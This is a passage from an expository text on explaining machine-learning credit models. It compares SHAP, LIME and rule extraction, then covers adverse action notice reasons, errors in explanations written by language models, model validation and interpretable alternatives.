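The researchers also counted how many of the four reasons each pair of tools had in common for the same applicant. On the larger models, pairs of the SHAP tools in the table shared 1.8 reasons on average, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Mixed pairs, with one tool of each kind, shared about 0.35, a figure inferred from the published averages. On the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for SHAP pairs, 1.1 for LIME pairs and about 1.3 for mixed pairs.

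Part of this disagreement came from the larger models' many overlapping inputs. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a larger one has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools could then choose different inputs that mean nearly the same thing. When the researchers grouped the inputs into 14 categories, agreement on the larger models rose to 2.25 reasons for SHAP and 1.5 for LIME. But tools are also more likely to agree by chance with fewer categories, and a broad category may be too vague for an adverse action notice.

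Explanations also differed between models. The boosted trees and the larger neural network were almost equally accurate, but when the better SHAP tools explained both models' results for the same applicant, only 30% of the reasons matched. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the two models may rely on different inputs. Someone refused by two lenders with equally accurate models could therefore receive mostly different reasons that are all correct.

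For model risk management, the tools had to identify the inputs that drove a model's behaviour across all applicants and explain why its predictions changed on data from another period. Some tools found inputs that accounted for a significant part of both, while others chose inputs that did no better than random or closely correlated ones. These global explanations were lists of inputs. The study did not test surrogate trees or extracted rules, so it does not show whether rules would have been more useful to a validator.

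FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that no tool was best for all the regulatory tasks in the study. In a summary for policymakers, it suggests that regulators start by defining the qualities of a trustworthy explanation tool, so that all lenders use the same criteria.

The study has other limitations. The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs, so the companies could not turn their results into the reasons a lender would print on a notice. The researchers also spent less time refining their models than a lender would. Because the true reasons were unknown, the tests could compare the tools with each other and with the benchmarks but could not show that any tool was right.

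### Rule sets and LIME on the same models

In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, Moradi and Samwald (2020) compared a local method, LIME, more directly with a global one, MUSE, which produces two-level rule sets. They also tested their own method, CIE, which looks for combinations of input values strongly associated with one of the model's outputs.

They trained a neural network, a support vector machine (which separates classes with as wide a margin as possible) and boosted trees on each of three tabular data sets. To explain one person's result with MUSE, they used the rules that applied to that person. The table gives the share of individual cases in which each explanation predicted the model's output, averaged over the three models:

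| Data | MUSE | LIME | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 87.4% | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| COMPAS risk scores | 86.6% | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| Thyroid disease | 81.9% | 88.3% | 88.0% |

On the Adult and COMPAS data, the global rules matched individual predictions more often than LIME did. This is surprising because LIME's inventors had argued that global approximations struggle to be right about particular cases. LIME did better on the thyroid data, possibly because more of its inputs are continuous and have a nearly linear relationship with the output.

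LIME also beat MUSE by 10 to 12 percentage points on three text-classification tasks. Moradi and Samwald attribute the gap to MUSE's reliance on common values, because common words rarely distinguish one type of text from another. MUSE could have a similar problem with credit data if a rare combination of inputs causes some refusals.

CIE's good results are weaker evidence because its inventors ran the comparison, wrote their own version of MUSE, and limited LIME to ten features per case.

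Bodria and colleagues did not measure the fidelity of any global method, but their 2021 benchmark shows that the best local method depends on the measure. These are their results for a boosted model trained on the German Credit data:

| Method | Fidelity | Faithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.999 | 0.16 | 26 |
| SHAP | 0.821 | 0.44 | 38 |
| Anchors | 0.802 | Not measured | 121 |
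| LORE | 0.982 | Not measured | 726 |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between an input's attribution and the effect of removing that input. LIME's surrogate matched the model almost perfectly, but its weights poorly predicted the effect of removing an input. SHAP had lower fidelity and higher faithfulness. However, SHAP does not fit a surrogate that can be compared with the model this way, so the researchers trained a separate classifier on the sum of each case's SHAP values. SHAP's fidelity score may partly reflect how well that classifier worked.

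LORE had high fidelity but by far the worst instability, meaning that its explanations differed the most between similar cases. However, Anchors and LORE produce rules, and a change in a rule is hard to compare with a change in a set of weights. The benchmark was also small, with 50 cases for fidelity and faithfulness and 30 for stability.

### Why fidelity scores are hard to compare

LIME's fidelity for boosted trees on the Adult data was 85.3% in Moradi and Samwald's experiment and 97.7% in the benchmark by Bodria and colleagues. The two models differed, but the choice of test cases could explain much of the gap. Moradi and Samwald explained the model's predictions for people in a test set. Bodria and colleagues describe fidelity as agreement on the cases used to train the surrogate, which for LIME are artificial copies.

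Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, show how much the test cases matter. The two American Express researchers compared LIME with a surrogate tree that has a separate linear model in each leaf. To train the tree, they took the 20 real records closest to the applicant and used a neural network to generate similar ones. They then tested each surrogate on its own training copies and on those of the other method:

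| Data | LIME, own copies | LIME, tree's copies | Tree, own copies | Tree, LIME's copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 89% | 72% | 98% | 74% |
| Breast cancer | 93% | 91% | 99% | 62% |
| Banknotes | 88% | 97% | 99% | 81% |
| Diabetes | 90% | 83% | 98% | 79% |

The tree had better fidelity on its own copies, but LIME lost less fidelity when the copies changed and improved on the banknote data. Lahiri and Edakunni conclude that the tree's copies represent the area around a case better and contain less noise. Another possible reason is that LIME's copies covered a wider area. A surrogate trained on a wide area may work reasonably well in a small part of it, while one trained on a small area has no information about the rest.

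On the COMPAS data, LORE's surrogate agreed with a random forest on 99% of the artificial cases around each person. In a separate test with a smaller forest, LORE's rules were applied to real records. A typical rule covered 48% of the records but gave the forest's answer for only 13% of those it covered. On the German Credit data, the corresponding figure was 96%. High local fidelity therefore does not guarantee that a rule will work for other people who meet its conditions.

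The same problem can reverse a comparison between a local and a global surrogate. Take the LIME explanation of the applicant with all four adverse factors, fitted at a width of 1.5, and the one-rule surrogate that declines anyone with a short history and high utilisation. To compare them fairly, we turn LIME's predicted score into a decision with the lender's cut-off of 3.5. The table shows how often each agrees with the model's decision:

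| Surrogate | LIME's weighted copies | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, width 1.5 | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| One decline rule | 76.7% | 95.6% |

LIME does better than the rule on the copies near the applicant but worse across all applicants. Comparing LIME's local result with the rule's global result would make the rule look more than 12 points better, even though it does worse near this applicant.

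An R² from a study of local surrogates also can't be compared with a percentage agreement from a study of extracted rules. R² measures errors in the score, while agreement counts only errors that put the score on the wrong side of the cut-off. LIME, for example, has an R² of 0.88 on its own copies but matches the model's decision for only 83.0% of them.

Local and global explanations also differ in how much a person has to read. A LIME explanation with ten weights is short, but a lender with 3,000 refused applicants would have 3,000 of them, whereas a single tree with eight leaves would cover every applicant. Moradi and Samwald tested this by combining LIME's local explanations into one summary for each class. On a set of questions sorted by topic, fidelity was 60% with ten words per class and 84% with thirty. To reach 76% fidelity with a single global explanation of the same data, CIE needed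 40 conditions, LIME 70 and MUSE 80.

Rule counts can be misleading when a method spreads its rules across several trees. In *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025) divide the data into regions along the boundary between two classes and fit a small tree in each. They fitted the trees to real outcomes, not to a black-box model, so their results concern size and not fidelity. On electricity-market data, a single tree with 550 leaves was 83.8% accurate, and their trees were 83.7% accurate with about 26 leaves each. However, the 25 regions together had about 655 leaves. On a simpler artificial data set, the single tree had 237 leaves and the small trees had about 44 in total. In either example, someone asking about one case would need to read only one small tree, but a validator would have to read them all.

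A fair comparison would test both kinds of explanation on the same real cases, with the same measure and a stated limit on the length of the explanations. It would report results both near individual applicants and across the whole population. None of the experiments described here does all of this for a lender's production model.

### Fidelity for different groups of people

An explanation can also be more accurate for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this for two local and two global methods. The study explained two types of black-box model on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, comparing groups by sex or race depending on the data.

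The average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups was as high as 7%, and fidelity for the worst-served group was as much as 21% below the overall average. The second gap can be much larger than the first when one small group has poor explanations and the others have similar, better ones.

The difference between groups can also hide how a model treats them. Suppose the four-factor lender has two groups of applicants, A and B, who are alike except that 20% of group A and 40% of group B have a delinquency. The one-rule surrogate ignores delinquencies, so it gives this picture:

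| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines | 16.4% | 20.8% | 4.4 points |
| Rule declines | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0 |
| Rule agrees with the model | 95.6% | 91.2% | 4.4 points |

The model refuses group B more often, but someone who judged the lender by the rule would conclude that both groups had the same refusal rate.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a decline counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the surrogate's error for an applicant is its output minus the model's. Then, for any two groups:

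surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error for B − average error for A

Each gap is group B's refusal rate minus group A's. In the example, both sides equal −4.4 percentage points. The errors keep their signs, so a wrong refusal and a wrong approval cancel out. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the correct gap between two groups and still be wrong about many people in one of them. A validator should check both the average error and the share of decisions that match.

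The researchers tried to reduce the differences in fidelity between groups by giving some groups more weight when fitting the surrogates. This helped in some cases, depending on the data and the method, but did not remove the differences. The researchers also found that surrogates can use information about group membership indirectly, through other inputs, which contributes to the problem. In a simulation of people making decisions with the help of explanations, larger differences in fidelity could lead to less accurate decisions for some groups. The simulation did not involve real decision-makers, so it shows a possible harm but not how often it occurs.

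### Experiments with users

Fidelity tests do not measure whether people understand an explanation. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand, how well they conveyed the model's logic, their size and their relevance. For tabular data, CIE averaged 3.49, LIME 2.91 and MUSE 2.24.

The tabular examples came from the Adult and COMPAS data, where MUSE had matched the neural network's predictions more often than LIME did. The participants therefore gave lower ratings to the method with higher fidelity. They may have had good reason to find MUSE's rules harder to read, but a lender relying on such ratings would have chosen the method with lower fidelity.

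A stronger test is to ask people to predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with LIME, Anchors and three other methods. In one test, participants studied explanations and then predicted the model's outputs for new cases. In another, they saw the explanation for a case and predicted how the output would change if the case were changed. The researchers found clear benefits in very few conditions. LIME helped people predict a model of tabular data, and a method based on similar examples helped with altered cases. Anchors had no clear effect. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

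Experts can have the same problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used SHAP and an inherently interpretable model to look for common faults in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. A validator who misreads an attribution chart may approve a faulty model even if the chart's numbers are correct.

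Balagopalan and colleagues cite further evidence of excessive trust. In one experiment, people who saw explanations of a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. In another, the explanations people found most useful were also the ones they trusted when they should not have. A lender testing explanations on its staff should therefore include cases in which the model or the explanation is wrong and count how many of these errors the staff notice.

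## Giving a declined applicant the reasons

A credit model produces a single number, but an adverse action notice has to list the main factors behind a refusal. To get from one to the other, a lender has to:

1. group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise
2. choose a reference applicant for comparison
3. calculate how much each factor contributed to the difference between the two scores
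4. rank the factors and keep the largest
5. put them into words
6. check the result against the model

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, gives a detailed procedure for the first four steps. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with a working group of banks, describes how lenders handle all six steps.

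Neither approach takes the reasons from a surrogate. FinRegLab says some lenders at first fitted a linear "proxy" model to the black-box model's outputs and explained the proxy. It says nobody should use such methods for notices because they are too inaccurate. An extracted tree is also a proxy, so the same objection applies unless the tree reproduces the model exactly. Nair and colleagues object to LIME because a local linear model may fit badly when the declined applicant and the reference are far apart. They calculate contributions by querying the model itself.

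### Grouping the inputs

FinRegLab gives an example in which the four inputs with the largest Shapley attributions are all counts of recent delinquencies on bank or retail cards. Without grouping, the applicant would get nearly the same reason four times. Summed by theme, the attributions are 0.7 for delinquencies, 0.2 for utilisation, 0.1 for unsecured balances and 0.1 for bankruptcies, so all four themes appear in the notice.

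According to FinRegLab, most lenders calculate an attribution for every input and then add them up. For closely correlated inputs, Nair and colleagues instead switch the whole group from the reference's values to the applicant's at once. This avoids some impossible records. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that utilisation is the card balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of the three would describe an applicant who could not exist. They also note that the two methods generally give different totals. In one of Nair and colleagues' examples, three measures of overdue debt contributed 4.55 log-odds when added up and 4.48 when switched together, a difference too small to affect the ranking.

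A lender can't tell from a group's contribution which input to name. If balance, limit and utilisation together count against an applicant, the cause could be a high balance or a low limit. Some lenders also avoid combining data from different sources, such as debts from a credit bureau and income from bank statements. Keeping them apart helps an applicant work out which record contains an error.

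Some inputs already summarize others. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found that a previous default ranked only sixteenth of 17 inputs in their credit model. They attribute this to another input, an internal loan grade that already reflected the applicant's credit history. They warn that a notice omitting the default might be accurate about the model but still mislead the applicant about the decision. Naming the grade instead would hardly be more useful than saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards, a reason that Regulation B does not allow.

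### Calculating contributions from a reference applicant

Nair and colleagues use Baseline Shapley, which is Shapley attribution with a single reference applicant. For two factors, the contribution of the first is

E₁ = ½[f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + ½[f(D, A) − f(A, A)]

where f is the log-odds of default, D means the declined applicant's value and A the value of the approved reference. The first bracket changes factor 1 while factor 2 has the declined applicant's value, and the second changes it while factor 2 has the reference's value. With K factors the method needs 2ᴷ model outputs, which is 16 for four factors and about a million for twenty.

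If an applicant to the four-factor lender has all four adverse factors and the reference has none, this gives the attributions from the first section: 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for short history and high utilisation. A notice with two reasons would therefore list delinquency and inquiries.

The choice of reference affects this result. Nair and colleagues say that any reference in the approved region works mathematically. In their example, which uses simulated credit card data, the lender declines anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. One declined applicant has a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. Length of credit history accounts for 59% of the difference between them and inquiries for 36%. But the explanation covers a difference of 3.24 in log-odds, and the applicant exceeded the cut-off by only 0.22, so it mostly explains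 why the applicant was not an exceptionally safe borrower.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. A notice explains why the lender declined an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. One of the two example methods in Regulation B's official comments uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. The notice is also meant to tell applicants where they fell short, and they don't need to match the safest borrowers to qualify.

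FinRegLab reports that many lenders replace the default reference in SHAP software, often a random sample of the development data, with approved applicants. Others use all applicants or the best score the model can give. Lenders that use the best score do not have to change the reference whenever the cut-off moves.

The table shows how four references would affect the notice for the applicant with all four factors. Where the reference is a group, the contributions are averages over its members.

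| Reference | Short history | High utilisation | Delinquency | Many inquiries | Two stated reasons | Score after correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse factors | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | Delinquency, inquiries | 4.0 (declined) |
| All applicants | 1.96 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 1.88 | Delinquency, short history | 2.5 (approved) |
| All approved applicants | 2.23 | 1.77 | 2.53 | 1.97 | Delinquency, short history | 2.5 (approved) |
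| Approved applicants closest to the cut-off | 2.23 | 1.77 | 0 | 2.50 | Inquiries, short history | 3.0 (approved) |

The two comparisons in the official comments, adapted here to Shapley attribution, lead to different notices. When the reference is the approved applicants closest to the cut-off, the applicant's delinquency contributes nothing, even though it adds 3 to the score, because everyone at the highest approved score of 3.0 also has a delinquency. A lender that left it out of the notice would have to explain why it was not a principal reason.

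Even among references near the boundary, the choice can change the leading reason a declined applicant is given. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the declined applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula while keeping the same references changed it for only about 7%.

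In the most pronounced example, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of the available card credit. The random references also used 53% on average, so card use contributed −0.07 and delinquency 1.87. The similar references all had delinquencies as well, but used only 27% of their credit. Against them, card use contributed 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. Because the choice of references can change which factor contributes most, a lender should fix its rule for choosing them before it sees the results, and record why it chose that rule.

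### Sharing out joint effects

When the reference has no adverse factors, the notice lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting both would still leave the applicant above the cut-off. Correcting only the short history or only the high utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

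Nair and colleagues split the 4 points equally so that the contributions add up to the whole difference without counting any effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues accept this as a reason for the method, but only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. Regulation B requires creditors to give the actual principal reasons, but it does not define the term that way or specify how to rank factors that work together.

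Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. In the earlier example of a penalty that applies when *either* of two factors is adverse, this method would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. It would also name short history and high utilisation as our applicant's reasons, but correcting both would leave a score of 5.5, and the applicant would still be declined. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason not to divide joint effects among factors automatically, but that this purpose does not supply an alternative rule.

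For this applicant, the lender could list all four factors, which is few enough to be helpful according to the official comments. With a larger model, it could treat an interacting pair as one factor. In this example, short history and high utilisation together contribute 4 and rank first, ahead of delinquency, so the notice could give "short credit history combined with high card utilisation" and "delinquency" as its two reasons. To do this, the lender has to know which inputs interact. An extracted rule set can help it find out, but the lender should still calculate the contributions from the model.

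### Wording and checking the reasons

A notice doesn't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low, but FinRegLab notes that applicants often find this useful. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how one lender groups SHAP values, ranks the groups by adverse impact and adds information about direction.

Stating a direction in a reason adds another way for it to be wrong. Many models treat very low credit use as risky as well as very high use, so "credit usage too high" would be false for some applicants. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, but length of credit history was still the second-largest adverse contribution against the random references. This was because the simulation was designed to make older files riskier for people with high utilisation. "Credit history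 too short" would have named the right feature but the wrong direction.

One remedy is to constrain the model so that an input can affect risk in only one direction. Nair and colleagues recommend this wherever experts expect such a relationship. In their example, a constrained neural network predicted new cases slightly better than an unconstrained one, with an AUC of 0.797 versus 0.787. FinRegLab warns that the constraint can make predictions worse when both very high and very low values of an input are risky. In that case, the lender needs separate wording for each extreme.

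Lenders also have to judge how much detail to give. "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps an applicant who never had such a delinquency spot the error. But it might lead someone else to pay the mortgage before other debts, even if missing payments on those debts would damage the score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

FinRegLab suggests testing each reason by replacing the inputs behind it with those of a randomly chosen low-risk applicant and checking whether the predicted risk falls as expected. Both reasons given to our applicant would pass, because correcting the delinquency lowers the score by 3 and correcting the inquiries lowers it by 2.5. The lender would discover that the omitted factors have larger individual effects only if it tested them the same way.

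### Extracted rules and counterfactual statements

Both rules extracted from the four-factor lender's model apply to this applicant, so approval requires one change to history or utilisation and another to delinquency or inquiries. Each of the four possible combinations leaves a score of 2.5 or 3.0.

The lender still can't simply copy its reasons from the rules. When several rules apply, they may contain more conditions than a notice can usefully list, and the rules don't rank those conditions. An approximate rule set may also be wrong or incomplete for a particular applicant. For example, the one-rule surrogate from earlier sections correctly predicts this refusal but omits delinquency and inquiries.

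Rules that show an applicant how to qualify also differ from the reasons required by US law, which are the factors the lender actually scored, whether or not the applicant can do anything about them. FinRegLab gives the example of a past bankruptcy, which stays on a credit report for years. If it was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it. Similarly, our applicant could qualify by lowering utilisation and waiting for the inquiries to drop off the record, but a notice listing only those two steps would omit the delinquency.

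In the United States, a counterfactual statement, which describes changes that would have led to approval, is best used in addition to the required reasons. In the European Union, such a statement is closer to the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Nair and colleagues consider using a counterfactual, the point on the approval boundary closest to the declined applicant, as the reference applicant. Only factors that differ between the two would then contribute. For our applicant, four approved records are equally close. If the reference is the one that keeps the short history and the delinquency, utilisation contributes 4, inquiries contribute 2.5 and the other factors contribute nothing. Each of the other three records would produce a different pair of reasons, so the lender's choice of record would determine the reasons in the notice.

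They mention two further difficulties. The lender estimates the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain, and giving every applicant a different reference may be hard to explain to customers. They also suggest looking for the closest approved record while changing only inputs the applicant can realistically alter. That would favour paying down a card over building a longer credit history.

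When the lender checks a counterfactual statement against the model, it should change linked inputs together. Lower utilisation, for example, requires a lower balance or a higher limit. The statement applies only to the current model and cut-off. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 3.5 to 2.75, an applicant who had followed the advice and reached 3.0 would still be refused. The lender can check a statement that begins "we would have approved this application if", but not one that begins "we will approve you if", which promises a future decision.

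### Explanations written by language models

Some researchers have proposed using large language models to turn attributions into readable explanations. The evidence differs sharply depending on whether the language model receives the attributions or must infer them.

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression and a boosted model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 inputs, then gave 500 cases from each to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt contained the correct ranking of inputs, the language models made one mistake in 3,000 outputs, when Claude wrote "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years" in the name of an input. The task was only to return a ranked list, so the result doesn't show whether the language models would describe the factors correctly in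 prose.

Without the ranking, the language models saw the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the loan's outcome, and had to name the four most important inputs. On average, between 6% and 23% of their choices were correct. Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would get about 17% right. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the models' range to between 18% and 52%. A more capable language model might guess better, but this information alone doesn't show how a particular lender's model combines its inputs. To work that out, the language model would need attributions or the ability to query the credit model.

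Written explanations can be wrong even when they are based on attributions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three inputs with the largest SHAP values for each of 400 people from four data sets on credit, employment and education. On the German Credit data, the share of factors given the correct direction ranged from 60.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 98.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at the highest score, a lender that sent 100,000 explanations with three factors each would give about 6,000 wrong directions.

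Across all four data sets, 86% of these errors presented a favourable input as a reason against the person. For example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour in the German Credit model. It sounds like a disadvantage, and GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly. The prompts in this experiment included the largest factors in either direction, so a lender could prevent many such errors by giving the language model only the factors that counted against the applicant.

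GPT-4o-mini tended to present checking-account status as the most important factor, whatever the SHAP values were. Checking-account status was the true top factor less often for women than for men, so the model identified the top factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men. Removing sex from the prompt would not close this gap, because the error depends on the other inputs. The two most accurate language models showed no significant differences of this kind.

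Pratama and Tseng examined one explanation in detail. A small language model with 2.7 billion parameters generated it for an applicant with a predicted 94% chance of default, who had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The explanation listed age, income and the purpose of the loan as factors that increased the risk, although all three had negative attributions. It omitted the size of the loan, which had the largest attribution. This case shows that a restrictive prompt does not guarantee an accurate explanation, but one case can't establish an error rate.

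They propose three automatic checks before a lender sends such a text:

- every factor in the text was among those supplied
- every stated direction matches the sign of the attribution
- the text includes the largest factor

If any check fails, the lender would use a fixed template instead. The checks need software to identify the claims in a text, and that software can also make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model for this and found its output fully correct for 94 of the 100 explanations they checked by hand. Regulation B requires the notice itself only to name the factors, so a lender can avoid the problem there by using a table that matches each factor to an approved phrase.

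## Using explanations to validate a model, or replacing the model

An adverse action notice concerns one applicant, but a validator has to judge whether a lender should use the model at all. Explanations show the validator where to look for faults. They don't prove that a fault exists or that the model is sound, because a surrogate can contain logic the model lacks and omit logic it has. If the model is too hard to check, the validator can ask the lender to replace it with one that people can read.

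### A validation procedure

A validator can combine local and global explanations in six steps:

| Step | What to use | Result that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | The model's purpose and the law that applies to it | Nobody can say which answer would count as a failure |
| Look for implausible or prohibited logic in the whole model | Extracted rules | The rules miss many refusals, and the lender has no other account of them |
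| Examine individual errors, and cases where the rules and the model disagree | Local explanations | The cases share a cause that the lender can't justify |
| Confirm each suspicion | Queries to the model itself | The model has the fault |
| Document the limits | Test results for both kinds of explanation | The lender intends to use the model outside those limits |
| Repeat after each change to the model | The same tests on the new version | The model's logic has changed and nobody can explain why |

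Validators can query a model to test whether a delinquency ever lowers the predicted risk, but whether the model is "sound" is too vague a question to test. The amount of testing should depend on what the model does. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination. Several described policies that rate each model's risk by how directly it affects consumers. Underwriting and pricing models got the deepest review.

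The interviewees also described how lenders review a model's inputs. They exclude protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining input has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and look for inputs that closely track a protected characteristic. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Such a review takes inputs one at a time, whereas extracted rules show how the model combines them. Suppose the four-factor lender retrains its model, and the validator extracts these rules from the new version:

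- Decline if history is short, utilisation is high and there is no delinquency.
- Decline if there is a delinquency and many inquiries.

All four inputs would pass the review, but under these rules some applicants could be approved because they missed a payment. This might happen if the lender's loan officers had approved people with a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency only after extra checks, so that those in the records repaid unusually well. The model would then predict the recorded outcomes accurately, so outcomes analysis would not reveal the problem.

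A validator could miss the fault if the rules were less detailed. Without the words "and there is no delinquency", the rules would still match the new model's decision for 98.2% of applicants. The other 1.8% all have a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, but few inquiries. A validator who noticed the mismatch could use local explanations to examine some of these applicants.

Those explanations might be falsely reassuring. For such an applicant, LIME gives the delinquency a weight of +1.5 at a kernel width of 1.5, and −0.9 at a width of 0.5. The delinquency's Shapley attribution relative to a clean record is +1.7. Two of the three explanations therefore show the delinquency raising the risk, although removing it would increase the log-odds added by the adverse factors from 3 to 4. Those two explanations average over altered records with a long history or low utilisation, where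 a delinquency does raise the risk.

Local explanations also help validators investigate bad predictions, but a single default does not show that the model was wrong. If a model correctly predicts a 1% chance of default for applicants with no adverse factors and about 17% for those with only a delinquency, some of these applicants will still default. Validators should look for groups that default more often than predicted, then explain cases from those groups.

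To confirm the suspicion about delinquencies, the validator could take 1,000 typical applicants and query the new model twice for each, once with a delinquency and once without. Adding the delinquency lowers the predicted risk for the 120 with a short history and high utilisation. For 90 of them, it changes a refusal into an approval. This should stop the validator from approving the model, however closely the rules match it.

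Querying the model can also rule out a problem that a surrogate suggested, as in the "under 25" example. But even if the model does not use age, another input may act as a proxy for it, and checking for this requires data on the groups concerned. Black and colleagues found that lenders often let only their compliance and risk teams see such data. One engineer said that developers were told to change a model but were not allowed to see the analysis that had found the problem. A validator who can see the data should at least tell the developers which input or rule to investigate.

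The record of limits should include which applicants the tests covered, how many refusals the rules missed, and which explanation settings the validator used. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to inform the relevant people of the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

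The validator should repeat the tests when the lender retrains the model, changes an input or moves the cut-off. The old and new versions in this example disagree on only 1.8% of applicants, so overall accuracy might hardly change. Under the guidance, banks should also monitor models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code.

Validating a model doesn't help if the lender can ignore the result. Black and colleagues' interviewees said that business executives could reject fair lending teams' advice on models and accept the legal risk. A lender should decide before testing who has the authority to stop a model, and should require anyone who overrules the validator to record the reasons.

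### When extracted rules make the decisions

A lender that has extracted a good set of rules may want to use it in place of the model, but it would be safer to validate the rules as a model too. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The lender might argue that two short rules are not complex and produce a decision instead of an estimate. However, the exclusion for rule-based processes does not cover rules with a statistical basis, and the lender would be using the extracted rules to judge credit risk.

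A policy of refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy might qualify for the exclusion if the lender adopted it without any statistical analysis. An extracted rule with the same wording probably would not, because the exclusion depends on where the rule came from as well as what it does.

Validating the rules also matters in practice, because rules that are good enough to explain a model may be too inaccurate to make decisions. The guidance warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose brings additional uncertainty. If the four-factor lender made decisions with the one-rule surrogate, it would also approve the 44 applicants in every 1,000 whom its model refuses but the rule does not. Each has about a 71% chance of default, so the expected number of defaults would rise from about 47 to 78, an increase of two thirds with only 5% more loans.

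The lender could not easily find this out from its own records, because it refused those 44 people under the old model and so has no repayment history for them. A validator would need data from another source, or a small trial with strict limits on lending.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions, which would avoid the need to explain them. Besides objecting that an explanation may be unfaithful, Rudin disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful features, such as payment history and income.

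Rudin reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Larger improvements came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. Comparisons on fixed benchmark data don't measure this advantage of a readable model.

A black-box model with an explanation also gives the lender two models to troubleshoot instead of one. A model that needs many inputs is also more prone to data-entry mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if people mistyped 1% of these entries, more than half of all forms would contain at least one mistake. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

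CORELS, the algorithm that produced the list, searches for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The lender directly controls the length of the list by choosing λ. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can require a lot of computation.

The four-factor model also has a readable equivalent. A scorecard can reproduce its decisions exactly, but only if it includes a characteristic that combines two factors. It would give 4 points for short history together with high utilisation, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for many inquiries, and decline anyone who scores more than 3.5. Rule extraction could help a developer find the combination. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a similar 2022 method, which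 adds effects found by decision trees to a logistic regression.

One of the two requirements Rudin suggests would forbid using a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter version, in which the firm must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This would be very difficult, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. According to the paper, black-box models would rarely if ever meet the standard.

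Rudin's weaker proposal would require firms that introduce a black-box model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A validator can ask for this without a change in the law. The comparison should use the same applicants and inputs, and the developers should put real effort into the interpretable model.

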